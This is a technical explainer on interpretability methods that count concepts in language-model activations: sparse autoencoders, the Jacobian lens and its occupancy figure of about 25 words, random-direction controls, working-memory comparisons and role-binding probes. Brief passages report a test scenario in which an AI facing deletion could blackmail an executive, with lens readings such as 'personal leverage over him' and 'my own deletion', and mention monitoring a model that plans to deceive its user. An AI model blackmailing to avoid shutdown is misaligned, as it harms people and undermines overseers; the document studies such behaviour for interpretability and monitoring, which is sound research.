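The best dictionary size and number of active entries depend on the purpose. Gao and colleagues looked for the single SAE entry that best predicted the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Results generally improved with more entries in total, but they improved and then got worse as more entries were active at once. Entries were easiest to explain by simple patterns of tokens when few were active. Someone who wants to detect a rare concept may need a much larger dictionary than someone who wants a readable summary of a layer. Templeton and colleagues, for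 instance, found that a larger SAE had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

Better reconstruction isn't a goal in itself. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with one active entry, by having an entry for every point in the space. Its L0 would be 1 and its inventory would be infinite, but we would learn nothing about the model from either.

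One count would be privileged only if several methods produced it without the researcher setting it in advance. Separate training runs and different sparsity rules would have to recover the same entries, and a meta-SAE would have to break those entries down no better than it breaks down random directions. Experiments that change activations would also have to show that later layers use each entry as a unit. Engels and colleagues' experiments on the circles that represent weekdays and months provide such evidence, but only for a few concepts.

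The number of live entries would also have to stop growing as the dictionary grew, for reasons other than entries dying in training. Even then, the SAE might only have run out of examples. In Michaud and colleagues' simplest model, an SAE finds features in order of how common they are, so a concept that rarely appears in its training text would be one of the last it found. A convincing plateau would have to persist when researchers added more, and more varied, text.

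## The estimate of about 25 active word directions in the J-space

A count from an SAE changes with the dictionary size and the sparsity rule, both of which the researcher chooses. The dictionary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* involves less choice because it has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues calculate these directions from the model instead of training an SAE to find them. They ask how much content that the model could put into words is active at one token and one layer, which is a narrower question than how many concepts the layer stores.

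The question of how much content is active at once comes from global workspace theory. In this theory, the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small shared workspace makes a few of their results available to all the others. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it, but it holds little at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude. If they are right, we can learn more about the model's reasoning from how much verbalizable content is active at a given moment than from how much a layer can store.

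One of their experiments shows why they think these word directions matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". The same kind of swap produced the intended answer on 70% of 50 two-step factual prompts. Anthropic's plain-language summary adds that these patterns have this causal role even though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations, which is a reason to count them separately from the rest of the activation.

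### From a small change to a word direction

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position t and at later positions. If δ is small enough, the effect is nearly linear, so a matrix describes it:

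change in h_final at position t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

This matrix, the Jacobian, has d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general tendency to say a word and the particular use it is making of the concept in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average:

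J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's original training data. It includes later positions because a model may represent a word that it will output only several tokens later, or only if asked.

The last step turns J_ℓ into word directions using the unembedding matrix, W_U, a fixed matrix that converts the final activation into token scores and has one row per token. The product W_U J_ℓ also has one row per token, and the row for "spider" is the J-lens direction for "spider" at layer ℓ. Its inner product with δ is the average change in the score for "spider" that δ would cause.

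A two-dimensional example shows the effect of averaging the Jacobian. Suppose the row for "spider" in W_U is (1, 0), so only the first number of the final activation affects its score. In one context, the first row of the Jacobian is (1, 2), so adding 1 along the first axis of the earlier activation raises the score by 1, and adding 1 along the second axis raises it by 2. In another context, the first row is (−1, 2). The average of the two rows is (0, 2), because the effects along the first axis cancel. The J-lens direction therefore points along the second axis, where a change had the same effect in both contexts. The older logit lens applies W_U directly to the intermediate activation, as if J_ℓ were the identity matrix, so its direction for "spider" would point along the first axis, which has no effect on average.

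To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's final normalisation, and multiply the result by W_U to get a score for each word. They then rank the words by score. The ranking roughly follows the activation's inner products with the J-lens directions, so one can also check a single word without ranking the whole vocabulary.

J_ℓ can be calculated in several ways. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. The researchers also tried ignoring the effect of a change on the model's attention patterns, restricting the average to the current token or to later tokens, and replacing averages across prompts with medians. They checked how often the top words included an intermediate step that the model had to work out, such as "spider" above, and found fairly consistent results.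 With as few as 10 prompts, the J-lens did better on such tests than the logit lens and a trained alternative called the tuned lens. These checks concern the reading of individual words, so they don't show whether the count of 25 would change under the same variations.

### The J-space as a union of cones

For a given limit k, the J-space is the union of cones, each made up of the nonnegative combinations of k J-lens directions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ cones. An activation's J-space component is the point in these cones nearest to it, and its non-J-space component is the remainder.

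The formal definition in the appendix doesn't quite match this description. It defines the set as

F = ⋃ span{vᵢ : i ∈ S}, over all sets S of k directions

The formula uses spans, which allow negative weights, although the text around it describes nonnegative combinations. The nearest-point calculation in the appendix also projects onto these spans.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example with three arrows in the plane and k = 1, the share for (−1, 0) is 100% under the formula but 25% when weights can't be negative. For any activation, the J-space component given by the formula reproduces at least as much of the activation as the component defined in the text. The measurements use nonnegative weights, so the definition with cones applies to the figure of 25.

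The researchers set the limit k partly from the number of directions they found meaningfully active at a time, which was about 25. They usually set k to at most 25, and they use 16 in some experiments. When k is 25, every point in the J-space is by definition a sum of at most 25 directions. The empirical claim is that real activations use about that many.

### Counting the active directions

Counting the words with high scores is an unreliable way to count active words, because J-lens directions overlap and a single active direction also gives related words high scores. Suppose the directions for "limit", "Limit" and "number" all have length 1. The first two have an inner product of 0.9, and "number" is perpendicular to both. If an activation is the "limit" direction plus half the "number" direction, the inner products are 1 for "limit", 0.9 for "Limit" and 0.5 for "number". The top two words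 are then "limit" and "Limit", even though the activation is made up of "limit" and "number".

Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, which chooses directions one at a time. The remainder starts as the whole activation. In each round, the program finds the direction with the largest inner product with the remainder and adds it to the chosen set. It then adjusts the weights of all the chosen directions to reduce the squared error and subtracts the new reconstruction from the activation to get the next remainder. The standard version adjusts the weights by taking a step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which takes less computation than solving for the best weights exactly. The version used here also keeps every weight nonnegative.

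In the "limit" example, the program chooses "limit" first. Subtracting it leaves half the "number" direction, whose inner product with "Limit" is zero. The program therefore chooses "number" next, and these two directions complete the reconstruction.

With a real activation, the program could keep adding directions almost indefinitely, so the researchers stop counting when the next J-lens direction improves the reconstruction by less than a random control does at the same stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first four J-lens directions add 2%, 1.1%, 0.6% and 0.35% of the activation's squared length, while the first four random ones add 0.45%, 0.42%, 0.40% and 0.38%. The fourth J-lens direction adds less than the fourth random one, so the count stops at three.

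### What random directions achieve

A typical random direction contributes almost nothing in thousands of dimensions, but the program picks the best from a very large set. The following illustrative calculation, which does not come from Gurnee and colleagues, assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Llama 3.1 8B has that width, according to *jspace-lenses*, a collection of J-lens files from an independent replication of the method. Anthropic's models may be wider.

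An activation x of length 1 typically has an inner product of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, with a random unit vector. A random direction therefore captures on average 1/4,096, or about 0.024%, of the squared length of x.

These inner products closely follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64. The largest of 100,000 such numbers is usually about 4.3 standard deviations above zero. The best direction therefore captures

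(4.3/64)² = 18.5/4,096 ≈ 0.45%

This is more than 18 times the average, and the whole advantage comes from having 100,000 directions to choose from.

Random directions in this many dimensions barely overlap, so the second pick is close to the second-best direction in the original set, the third pick to the third-best, and so on. The 25th-best is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero and adds about 0.30%. Together, 25 picks capture roughly 8% to 9%, which is less than 25 times 0.45%, or 11%, because each pick adds less than the one before.

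The result is the same for any activation x if the directions are random and unrelated to it. Without a control, a researcher could therefore report 25 "active" directions that reproduce nearly a tenth of an activation, even if the directions meant nothing.

Under these assumptions, the 25th J-lens direction counts only if it adds more than about 0.30% of the activation's squared length, which corresponds to about 5.5% of its length. The procedure leaves out words that are active more weakly than that. Doubling the model's width halves the chance contribution, so a wider model could have a higher occupancy only because weaker directions would pass the test.

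This reasoning assumes that the control, which the paper describes as a set of random directions "of the same size", contains as many directions as the vocabulary. The paper doesn't define the phrase. If the control were instead just 25 random directions, each would add at most about 0.024% on average, so the threshold would be less than a tenth as high and many more J-lens directions would pass. The first reading is more plausible, because only a control with the same number of candidates corrects for the advantage of choosing from a large set. Anthropic has released code for fitting and applying the J-lens under an open licence, but not model weights or text corpora, so outsiders can repeat the measurement on open models but not on Claude.

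The result also depends on how the random directions are distributed. Activations usually vary much more along some axes than others. If J-lens directions tend to align with the high-variation axes, they could outperform evenly spread random directions even if the match between directions and words were meaningless. In a separate analysis of SAE entries, Gurnee and colleagues used random directions with a matched covariance, so that they spread along each axis as the real ones do. For the occupancy measurement, they mention random directions but not matched covariance. A matched control would be stricter and could give a figure below 25.

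Even with a good control, the two curves may not cross exactly where the meaningful directions end. Suppose the first 25 J-lens picks are all meaningful and the remaining directions are unrelated to the activation. The program can still pick whichever remaining direction happens to match best, while the control has already used its 25 best chance matches. The J-lens could therefore stay ahead for several more picks and push the count above 25. Overlap between related words has the opposite effect, because a dictionary full of near-duplicates offers fewer independent chances of a lucky match. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the count is best read as approximate.

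### The count by layer

Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered by depth from 0 to 100. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero through the first third of the model, then rises to a plateau of about 25 across the workspace layers (about 38 to 92). The figure of 25 is a median, and occupancy varies with context, so it describes a typical position in these layers rather than a fixed set of 25 slots that are always full.

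The near-zero count in the early layers has at least two explanations. The model may not yet have computed anything it could express in words, or the J-lens may fail to read content that is there. Gurnee and colleagues consider both possible. The J-lens may be less accurate in early layers because its averaged Jacobian summarises the effect of many more layers there.

The geometry of the J-lens directions in early layers could also lower the count. There they lie mostly in a small linear subspace, whereas from the start of the workspace layers they spread over most of the residual stream. The early directions therefore overlap a lot, so each one picked leaves less for the others to add. Random directions from the whole space would soon do better unless the activation lay mainly in that subspace. This makes a count near zero weaker evidence that content is missing.

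Other measurements change at about the same depth. In the early layers, the scores that the J-lens gives to the vocabulary look like noise, but from about a third of the way through the model, a few words stand out clearly. The top word also starts to persist from one token to the next, as one would expect if it named the subject of a passage and not just the current word. In the last few layers, this persistence falls again, and the readings increasingly match the token that the model is about to produce. The researchers call these "motor" layers and exclude them from the workspace.

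These measurements all use the J-lens, so a flaw in the lens could affect all of them. An experiment with ambiguous words gives more independent evidence. The researchers took 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, using 16 pairs of countries. They gradually changed the proportions and measured how far each layer's activation moved from the one for the first country toward the one for the second.

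In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed. This measurement uses whole activations, not J-lens directions. It supports the idea that the model changes how it processes concepts at that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could verbalize. The boundaries are approximate. The researchers note that sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that in some models they are more gradual.

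### Directions and ideas

Occupancy counts the J-lens directions that are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this is not necessarily the number of active concepts, because several directions may together represent one broader concept. Their separate experiments with word lists suggest that far fewer unrelated ideas are active at once.

In their analysis of Sonnet 4.5 computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers found several directions for one idea. They used gradient pursuit at each layer and token and grouped the directions that seemed to belong together. The group for the intermediate result 21 also included directions for "twent", "26" and "29". The researchers explain that gradient pursuit can pick a close but wrong word while a representation is still forming and find the right one only a few layers later. More than one combination of overlapping directions can approximate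 the same activation, so a different search method might choose different words and perhaps a different number of them.

The figure of 25 also applies to one layer at a time. On a version of the same sum in Claude Opus 4.5, the number 21 first topped the J-lens ranking at around layer 71. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. A single token can therefore have more active words across all the model's layers than at any one layer.

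The count also doesn't distinguish words that the model is using from words that are merely active. In another experiment, the J-lens readings for Spanish passages contained "Spanish" at similar rates whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions, the model named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so only the naming task depended on the "Spanish" direction.

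## The case that only a few separate ideas are held at once

An occupancy of 25 is high for a global workspace. In global workspace theory, the human workspace is a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time, which is why people absorbed in one task can miss something obvious in front of them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the 25 active words with the three or four items that psychologists usually credit to human working memory, and argue that the J-space really holds less than the figure of 25 suggests.

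Anthropic invited commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. They point out that the method extracts output tokens, and that several tokens can name aspects of a single object or scene. If the active words are "sand", "waves", "towel" and "sunburn", for example, most people would call that one scene, a day at the beach. They suggest that the J-space may hold a single "state of mind" at any moment, rather than dozens of independent contents. They now cite the list experiment as support, but they made the argument in a first draft before they knew the experiment's results, which counts in the argument's favour.

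### How one idea can occupy several directions

The vocabulary contains duplicates. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may all have separate tokens although they mean the same thing. Gradient pursuit removes some of this duplication, but related words that are less similar are harder to handle.

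Suppose all animals share a direction c, and each animal also has its own direction u, perpendicular to c and to the other animals' directions. Let the J-lens direction for each animal word be an equal mix of the two:

vᵢ = (c + uᵢ)/√2

If an activation contains only c, which represents animals in general, one animal word reproduces half of the activation's squared length. Two words reproduce two thirds, because the parts specific to each word partly average out, and n words reproduce n/(n+1).

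If c makes up a tenth of a larger activation's squared length, the fourth animal word adds 0.5% of the total, more than the roughly 0.4% that a random control would add at the same stage with 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. The fifth adds 0.33%, slightly less than the control, so the occupancy is four, although the activation contains one idea. If the vocabulary had a word whose direction pointed along c, the occupancy would be one.

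Researchers who study human memory also have to decide what to count. Cowan, Donnell and Saults, in *A List-Length Constraint on Incidental Item-to-Item Associations*, write that many studies indicate a central limit of three to five items. An item can be a chunk, a group of elements that a person treats as a unit. Someone who knows a little history can hold the twelve digits 106614921789 as three dates. The human limit should therefore be compared with the number of groups among the 25 words, which occupancy doesn't measure. The human figure is also in dispute. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) describes five experiments that compare a four-unit model of the limit with a seven-unit one.

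### Eighty words and a comma

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a more functional measure of capacity. They gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they found every list word's best J-lens rank across the workspace layers and counted the word as present if that rank was in the top 25. Some lists contained a single family of related words, such as animals, and others contained random, unrelated words.

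When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list went on, because all but the most recent few words dropped out. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present.

Lists of related words gave a different result. Nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After "shark", the readout at layer 79 contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout whether or not they had appeared in the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represented the shared category through the directions of its members, rather than retrieving many separate entries.

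They also changed the category partway through. When colours followed eight animals, colour words took over the readout after a single colour and displaced most of the animals. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category, a category's words appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block's start. They stayed throughout their own block, long after the model had read them, so the new category, rather than the amount of intervening text, displaced them.

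Dehaene and Naccache summarise these results as one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. But the experiment counts words, so treating a family of 80 words as one idea is an interpretation, though a natural one.

### What the numbers six and one depend on

Nearly 80 words can all be in a top 25 because the study takes each word's best rank across the workspace layers. The workspace contains 14 of the 25 sampled layers, so each comma offers 14 × 25 = 350 top-25 places. At one layer, at most 25 of the 80 words can count as present. Luck contributes little to the totals, since if ranks were random in a vocabulary of 100,000, an average of only about 0.3 of the 80 words would reach the top 25 at one or more of the 14 layers.

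Each component of a transformer reads the residual stream at its own layer, so no single component can use all 14 readouts together. One or two is therefore the better estimate of how many unrelated list words one processing step can use, while six is the number that appear across all the steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model gains capacity by storing different concepts in different layers.

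The count also depends on the cutoff of 25, because a looser cutoff can only add words. Gurnee and colleagues varied the cutoff near the end of the lists and compared the results with control words that never appeared in the prompt. The contrast between related and unrelated lists did not depend on the cutoff.

Ranking words is a cruder method than the one behind the occupancy figure, and it can miss active words. Words related to a strongly active one also score highly, as with "limit" and "Limit" earlier, and enough of them could push a weaker, unrelated word out of the top 25. The number of unrelated words that remain active could therefore be higher than one or two per layer.

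Ranking can also make a family look more active than it is. In the example with the shared animal direction, every animal word has an inner product of 0.71 with c, so all 80 would score highly even though the activation contained nothing specific to any of them. That would still support the few-ideas view, but the model would be representing the category through one shared direction, not 80 separate ones.

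Prediction could explain much of the family result too. After eight animals and a comma, another animal is the most likely next word. A model that was only predicting the next word would raise the J-lens scores of animals it hadn't read, then do the same for colours once the list reached them. Gurnee and colleagues leave out the "motor" layers, but acknowledge that predictions sometimes appear in earlier layers. "Swimming" is an odd guess for the item after "shark", so prediction probably isn't the whole explanation.

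Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. But in his part of the *External commentary*, he is not convinced of every detail in the paper's section on capacity and suspects that some results have alternative explanations.

### Holding two things at once

The two-task experiment largely avoided the problem of prediction because the model copied a fixed sentence, so its next words had nothing to do with the ideas it had to hold. In one version, the prompt told the model to concentrate on two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, while copying. In the other, it had to concentrate on a concept and work out 3² − 2.

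Gurnee and colleagues checked whether each task's content appeared in the J-lens top 10 at the copied tokens, using layers 67 to 92. Where one task's content appeared, they measured how often the other's did too. For the control, they took the second task's presence from a different prompt that gave the model only that task.

| Pair of tasks | Rate of sharing a token | Control rate |
|---|---|---|
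| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts shared tokens at close to the control rate. We would expect a higher rate if they had merged into one scene, such as a farm with an orchard, and few shared tokens if they had been competing for a single slot. In one example at layer 75, citrus and farm-animal words alternated in the ranking at the fragment "ook" of "crookedly", so two ideas can be present at the same layer and token. This is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of one idea, but it fits a limit of two.

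A concept and a computed answer appeared at the same token less than a third as often as the control. In the example, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on", as if the model alternated between them. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task, but in 72% when the model also had to hold a concept, a larger drop than for any other content.

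Dehaene and Naccache had proposed asking the model to hold two concepts at once, because they expected interference like that seen in people doing two things at once. The two-concept result went against that expectation, while the arithmetic result partly supported it. They describe the arithmetic result as a moderate decline in the model's performance, but the measured decline was in how often the answer appeared in the lens. The model may have represented the answer in some trials where it did not appear there.

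Capacity therefore seems to depend on what the model has to do with the contents as well as on how many there are. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) also found competition between tasks in a behavioural experiment. Each prompt gave the model a problem and then a sequence to count, and the model had to answer both. Control prompts of the same length, with the first answer already supplied, did not change the counting limits of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, so the extra text alone did not cause the losses in counting.

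Gemini's counting limit fell under every load based on grids or rows. Claude kept its count under the grid loads, but its accuracy on the grid problems dropped to between 66% and 79%. Claude's counting limit fell by 28% under a load based on rules and by 29% when it had to follow a chain of pointers. The running value in the pointer chain is easy to express in words, so the competition isn't limited to content that the J-lens would probably miss. These results show that the tasks interfere with each other, but not how many ideas a model can hold at once.

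### Looking back at earlier tokens

A word that is missing from the readout at a comma may still be available to the model. Through attention, a transformer can retrieve what it computed at any earlier token, as long as the computation happened at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the workspace therefore doesn't have to carry everything forward, whereas human working memory has no comparable store and fades within seconds. The model also only had to read the lists, so six may be the number of unrelated words that linger by default. A task that required the model to hold more might produce a higher number.

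In another experiment, the researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations throughout a user's message. When the model later had to name a thought that someone might have implanted, it named that word 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers disabled the 1% of workspace attention heads that best relay J-space content between tokens, but it did not fall when they disabled the same number of random heads.

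Dehaene and Naccache describe a related, still preliminary test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. Removing J-space content impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space therefore seems to help connect distant words. The result doesn't show whether "violin" stayed active throughout the gap or the model retrieved it at the end.

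In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested retrieval by giving models a stream of keys and values in which later values replaced earlier ones, then asking for the latest value of a key. Although the correct answer came just before the question, accuracy fell steadily towards zero with the logarithm of the number of replaced values. Longer values and more keys had the same effect. They attribute this to a limited capacity to resist interference, separate from the length of text a model can read.

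*Learning to Forget* (2026) emphasises that the wrong answers were systematically values the model should have discarded. Old entries were therefore still influencing the model, which we would not expect if it had lost everything outside a few slots. The decline was also steady, with no natural place to draw a limit such as four or six. We can't tell from either result what the J-lens would show during the task, but together they are a reason not to assume that the model has forgotten something because it is absent from a readout.

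The comparison with people also depends on what they have to remember. *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory* (Cowan, 2022) responds to Oberauer's proposal that people have a limit on linking words to their positions in a list but none on the words themselves. Cowan argues that the words have a limit too, because a person has to link each one to the current list and not to an earlier one. The family readout doesn't establish that kind of link, since it contains animals that the model hasn't read, so neither "nearly 80 words present" nor "six present" is a memory score.

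### An experiment to separate the two views

People who think the J-space holds a few ideas and people who think it holds 25 separate contents can agree on the occupancy figure, but they should expect different results when an experimenter changes one active direction and leaves the others alone.

An experimenter could ask the model to hold several unrelated words, such as a tool, a country and an instrument, while it copies a fixed sentence, and then ask for one of the words at random. From the question onwards, the experimenter would have to block the model's attention to everything before the question except one token of the copied sentence, so that the model could not look back at the list. The answer would then depend on what that token's activations contained. Adding words until the model failed to answer correctly would give a capacity closer to what human memory experiments measure.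 A version with only one word would show how much the attention block itself harms performance.

Gradient pursuit at the same token would measure the occupancy, and swaps would test whether the active directions work separately. If swapping "hammer" for "saw" changes only the answer about the tool, the model holds "hammer" as a separate idea. If the model can hold 25 such words at once, and swapping each one changes only the answer about that word, the few-ideas view is wrong.

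Related words need a slightly different test. A researcher could give the model ten animals to hold, then ask whether "otter" was among them. If the active directions carry separate contents, the model should distinguish the ten from other animals, and swapping "otter" for "badger" should reverse its answers about those two. If the directions jointly represent the idea of animals, the model should answer yes for almost any animal, and the swap should make little difference.

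## What a count of single-word directions leaves out

The occupancy estimates and the list experiments can detect a concept only if the J-lens has a direction for it, and the J-lens has directions only for single tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes the J-space from the model's actual "cognitive space", which researchers hope the J-space approximates. If Claude can hold content it could put into words but no single token names, the figures of 25 and under a tenth describe only part of what it could verbalize.

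### Words with no token of their own

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test scenario in which an AI system facing deletion could blackmail an executive over his affair. "Blackmail" is not a single token in Claude's vocabulary, and the top J-lens words for the scenario include the fragments "black" and "ext", which leave a reader to guess the full words. In another prompt, "photosynthesis" appears only as "phot".

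The count can be too high or too low when a concept has no single-word token. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, takes two directions for one concept. An abstract concept that draws slightly on the directions of dozens of words might add too little along any of them to exceed the random control, so it would count as zero.

The J-lens method doesn't extend easily to words made of several tokens. It gets a token's direction from the slope of that token's score, but a word like "blackmail" has no single score because the model scores its pieces separately. The model scores "black" first, and can score the next piece only once "black" is in the text.

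Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second tool, the template lens. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each word that end just before the word would naturally come, without using it. They ran the model over these passages and averaged its activations at the last position to get a mean μ_w for each word w. The word's template is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

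where μ is the mean activation over the passages, Σ is the covariance and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what the passages have in common. The inverse covariance then shrinks differences along axes where activations vary a lot anyway. If μ_w differs from μ by (3, 1), and the two axes are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1, the template is about (1/3, 1). The difference along the first axis is larger, but differences of that size are ordinary there.

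Templates come from averages of activations and J-lens directions from averages of slopes. Stein's lemma connects the two. For a Gaussian x and a smooth function g,

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that w comes next. If w is a single token, the left side is roughly the J-lens direction for w. On the right, weighting each activation by the probability of w gives μ_w − μ times the frequency of w, so the right side points along the template, apart from the small λ.

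The lemma can fail badly if x is not Gaussian. For example, if x is one-dimensional with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope of g(x) = x³ is 3. The right side of the lemma is the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian but 6 for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the lemma to interpret the whole J-lens. If activations were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian would be the matrix that best predicts the average of present and future final activations by least squares. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer activations have heavy tails and a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues don't treat the match as exact, and they derive a formula for the resulting error.

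The template lens works on longer words. On 126 prompts whose hidden intermediate word was one to four tokens long, it did about equally well at every length, while the J-lens did much worse as the word got longer. The template lens also made new swaps possible. When the researchers swapped the templates for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German.

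However, templates sometimes produce the model's final answer in early layers and skip the intermediate step. A few words also score highly on many texts they don't seem relevant to, and the researchers filter these out. Someone still chose the words in the inventory, so the template lens doesn't show how many concepts the model has.

### Phrases and the figure of 31%

Nobody could list every possible phrase in advance, so Gurnee and colleagues trained two more models to make an "oracle lens" for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reconstructor learns to turn a phrase into a template vector. The oracle receives an activation and proposes a set of phrases. It is trained with reinforcement learning to choose phrases whose vectors, in a nonnegative combination, reproduce as much of the activation as possible. The reconstructor stays frozen during this stage, which makes it harder for the two models to develop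 a private code.

In the blackmail scenario, the oracle's phrases at the sign-off of an email included "personal leverage over him", which is far clearer than the single word "black". Across the assistant's turns in held-out transcripts, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance.

This result doesn't show that the verbalizable space is at least three times as large as the J-space's reported share of under 10%, because whitening changes the units by rescaling activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along one axis and 1 along another. A component that reproduces only the second axis explains 1% of the ordinary variance but 50% of the whitened variance.

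The J-space figure is also an excess over random directions, but Gurnee and colleagues report no such subtraction for the oracle, which has far more candidates. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token sequences. If each sequence had its own random direction in 4,096 dimensions and a program could search them all, the best ten would reproduce about a fifth of any activation by chance. The oracle produces readable phrases and can't search nearly that many, so its chance level should be much lower, but only a control could show how much lower.

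Some of the 31% may also reflect prediction of upcoming text. At most positions, the phrases read like the next few words, though at full stops, line breaks and similar places they more often comment on the situation. In the blackmail scenario, one such phrase described the planned wipe as equivalent to "my own deletion". A researcher comparing the sizes of the two spaces would have to apply both lenses to the same activations of one model, use the same units and subtract a suitable random control from each. A comparison of Haiku 4.5's 31% with a figure for Sonnet 4.5 meets none of these conditions.

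### The distance between two candidate spaces

Gurnee and colleagues propose a way to compare the spaces that different lenses define. Let F be the union of cones for one dictionary at a given k, and let d_F(x) be the distance from an activation x to the nearest point of F. For a second space G,

Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

where the average runs over activations that the model actually produces. A one-sided version counts only the activations that G approximates worse than F:

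D(F → G) = √(average of max(0, d_G(x) − d_F(x))²)

D(F → G) is zero whenever G contains F. For example, suppose F uses the earlier three arrows in the plane with k = 1 and no negative weights, and G adds a fourth arrow, (−1, 0). Suppose also that half the activations are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0). Both spaces contain (1, 0), but only G contains (−1, 0), which is 0.87 away from F. Then D(F → G) is 0, while D(G → F) and Δ(F, G) are both 0.61.

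At a fixed k, adding a word or phrase can bring the space closer to an activation but never move it further away. The distances therefore approach a limit as the vocabulary grows, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this limit is well defined. It may still tell us very little, because if the phrases' directions eventually come close to every direction, the limit is the whole activation space even at k = 1, just as an infinitely large SAE dictionary could rebuild any activation from one entry. We would need a separate reason to stop adding phrases, such as evidence that the model doesn't use the new directions.

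Two lenses can also find different concepts even when Δ is small. If F is the horizontal axis and G the vertical axis, and every activation is (1, 1) or (1, −1), then each activation is exactly 1 away from both axes. Δ is therefore zero, even though F and G reproduce different parts of the activation.

### Who did what to whom

A lens with a direction for every word would still produce a list that doesn't show how the words relate. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, but only the first should worry someone monitoring the model. The plans differ in who deceives whom. Researchers call this matching of entities to roles "role-filler binding".

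Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space contains information about who acts on whom in three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote 2,400 sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied who acted, who was mentioned first and how the sentence was built, so that word order alone couldn't reveal each person's role. About three quarters of the way through each model, they split the activation at the end of the sentence into a J-space component of up to 16 directions and a remainder. They trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was acting or acted upon. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

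| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder without the J-space component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random 16-dimensional subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The random subspace did better than the J-space component in all three models, though by only 0.016 in the two Gemma models. It is also an imperfect control, because it uses the same 16 directions for every sentence, while the J-space search picks a new set each time. Fixed directions may be easier for a probe to use. A random dictionary as large as the vocabulary, searched in the same way, would be a closer match. The remainder's high score is stronger evidence, because it shows that almost all the role information survives without the J-space component.

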